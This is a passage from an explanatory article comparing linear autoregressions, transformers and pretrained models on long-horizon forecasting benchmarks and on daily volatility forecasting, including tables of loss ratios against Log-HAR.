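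Averaging the error over all steps partly hides how accuracy changes with the horizon. For electricity, the linear model's error is 27% smaller than FEDformer's over the first 96 steps, but appears to be only about 15% smaller over steps 337 to 720. The second figure is a rough estimate from the averages over 336 and 720 steps, because a separate model is fitted for each horizon.

The linear model also used more past values, 336 against 96 for the transformers. Zeng and colleagues explain that longer inputs did not help the transformers. But when they gave the linear model only 96 values on a similar set of electrical transformer readings, its error was slightly larger than FEDformer's at every horizon, so some of the linear model's success on that dataset came from its longer input.

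Zeng and colleagues also tested the models after shuffling the order of the past exchange rates. The error of FEDformer, one of the transformers, did not change, while the linear model's rose by 27%. A forecaster that ignores the order of the data has not learned its dynamics, so FEDformer's loss to the linear model is weak evidence that exchange rates are linear.

Newer transformers forecast better, but simple linear models have kept up on these benchmarks. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) describes a linear model, FITS, that matches PatchTST, one of the newer transformers, with fewer than a hundredth as many coefficients. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) surveyed about 35 small forecasting models, many of them linear, in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* and described models with hundreds to tens of thousands of coefficients as still competitive.

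To forecast 720 hours from the previous 720, an unrestricted linear model needs 519,120 coefficients. SparseTSF, one of the models in their survey, needs 925. It smooths the data, then forecasts each hour of the day from the same hour on the previous 30 days, using the same weights for all 24 hours. So few coefficients are enough because nearly all the standard benchmark series have a regular daily cycle, which a linear model can repeat. Exchange rates are the exception, and the no-change forecast beat every transformer that Zeng and colleagues tested on them.

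These benchmarks therefore leave out many of the series on which a linear forecast should fail. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) reports that linear models generally struggle with series that have no regular period, and with groups of series whose periods differ. Zeng and colleagues doubt that chaotic systems can be forecast over the long term, although Lapedes and Farber's network had already done well at long horizons on smooth, noise-free chaotic series.

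Zeng and colleagues trained each model on the earlier part of a series and tested it on the last fifth, so the test values were not in the training data. But researchers have reused the same test periods for years, and *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) warns that doing well on these benchmarks may have become a goal in itself. Some recent studies also compare linear models with old neural networks. In *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025), linear models forecast temperature far better than three early transformers, but none of the models received past temperatures as inputs, so the result does not concern autoregressions.

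### How a pretrained model forecasts

A pretrained model takes in the recent past of a new series, often several hundred values. Most models cut this input into short blocks and pass them through a network whose coefficients stay fixed after training. Some models forecast all horizons at once. Others produce a probability distribution for the next value or block and average many simulated paths, as in the Monte Carlo method for threshold models.

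A pretrained model's forecast is a nonlinear function of the past values even when the series is linear. To forecast an AR(1) series it has never seen, the model must in effect estimate the slope from the input, and a least-squares slope is a ratio of sums of products of past values. A pretrained model can therefore forecast more accurately than a fitted autoregression by estimating a linear rule better, so its greater accuracy is weak evidence that the series is nonlinear.

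### Pretrained models and volatility

Brini compared nine pretrained models with eight econometric ones at forecasting the daily volatility of 50 stocks, currencies and futures. The standard benchmark, HAR, is a linear autoregression with 22 lags but only four coefficients:

$$\hat\sigma_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\sigma_t + \beta_2\bar\sigma_t^{(5)} + \beta_3\bar\sigma_t^{(22)}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the day's volatility, and the other two terms are its averages over the last 5 and 22 days. Log-HAR applies the same equation to the logarithm of volatility. Brini re-estimated both models every day on the previous 1,000 days and iterated them to longer horizons.

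Even between the two benchmarks, HAR and Log-HAR, the linear model does well at short horizons and worse at long ones. Averaged over all assets, HAR's MSFE is about equal to Log-HAR's at one day, 4% larger at five days and 23% larger at 22. A likely reason is that volatility has extreme spikes. Suppose volatility jumps from its usual level of 1 to 8, and each model has one lag and a slope of 0.9. Ten days ahead, the linear model in levels forecasts 3.4 and the model in logarithms about 2.1, because a fixed slope in logarithms pulls large spikes down proportionally faster. Taking logarithms is a simple nonlinear change that needs no extra coefficients.

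The pretrained models improve on Log-HAR much less. The next table shows each model's loss divided by Log-HAR's, for two loss measures, QLIKE and MSFE. QLIKE depends on the ratio of realized to forecast variance and penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. A forecast of half the realized variance has a loss of 0.31, and one of twice the realized variance has a loss of 0.19. The QLIKE figures weight every asset equally, while the most volatile assets dominate the MSFE figures.

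| Model | QLIKE, 1 day | 5 days | 22 days | MSFE, 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM (pretrained) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (pretrained) | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Chronos-Bolt, larger version (pretrained) | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ARFIMA (linear in logarithms, long memory) | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

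All three pretrained models have their largest lead in MSFE at 22 days. TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt have their worst QLIKE results at that horizon, however, because they underestimate variance by more than Log-HAR does. Only TTM, the smallest of the nine models, beats Log-HAR at every horizon on both measures. When Brini adjusted the level of every model's forecasts, TTM's QLIKE lead disappeared at one and five days but remained at 22.

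Some of the gain at 22 days may come from longer memory. ARFIMA, whose weights on past values fade very slowly, reduces MSFE by about a third as much as TTM does at that horizon. Iterating the forecasts does not seem to put Log-HAR at a disadvantage, since Brini found that it was less accurate when it forecast the longer horizons directly.

A pretrained network may already have been trained on the test data. Developers do not publish all their training data, but Brini lists a dataset called exchange_rate among the data for one model, Toto, and the exchange rate benchmark above has almost the same name. To check for this overlap, Brini compared each model's accuracy before and after the date of its final weights. None of the nine models did significantly worse after that date at any horizon. However, TTM's lead over Log-HAR almost disappeared, with QLIKE ratios of 1.005 at one day, 0.997 at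 five and 1.030 at 22. The later period has only about 250 trading days, too few to tell whether the lead was lost or the change was due to chance.

Networks that Brini trained on one asset at a time did much worse. A recurrent network, which reads past values in order, had a QLIKE loss 5% above Log-HAR's at one day and about 20% above it at five and 22 days. These networks made direct forecasts and were refitted about once a month on 1,000 days of data. Brini concludes that TTM's advantage comes from training on many series. Estimation therefore seems to be a serious obstacle for flexible volatility models. But pretraining removed most of that obstacle and brought only a small gain over Log-HAR, which suggests that little nonlinearity is left to exploit once the data are in logarithms.

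Other work on volatility is more favourable to networks fitted to each asset. Brini cites a 2023 study by Christensen and colleagues in which machine-learning methods beat the HAR family, most clearly at longer horizons. Their training samples were nearly three times as long, but shortening them to 1,000 days did not fully explain the difference in results.

Brini cites a 2024 study in which Carriero and colleagues found that pretrained models were not yet a clear replacement for standard econometric models in forecasting macroeconomic series. That study predates several of the models in the volatility comparison, including TimesFM 2.5.
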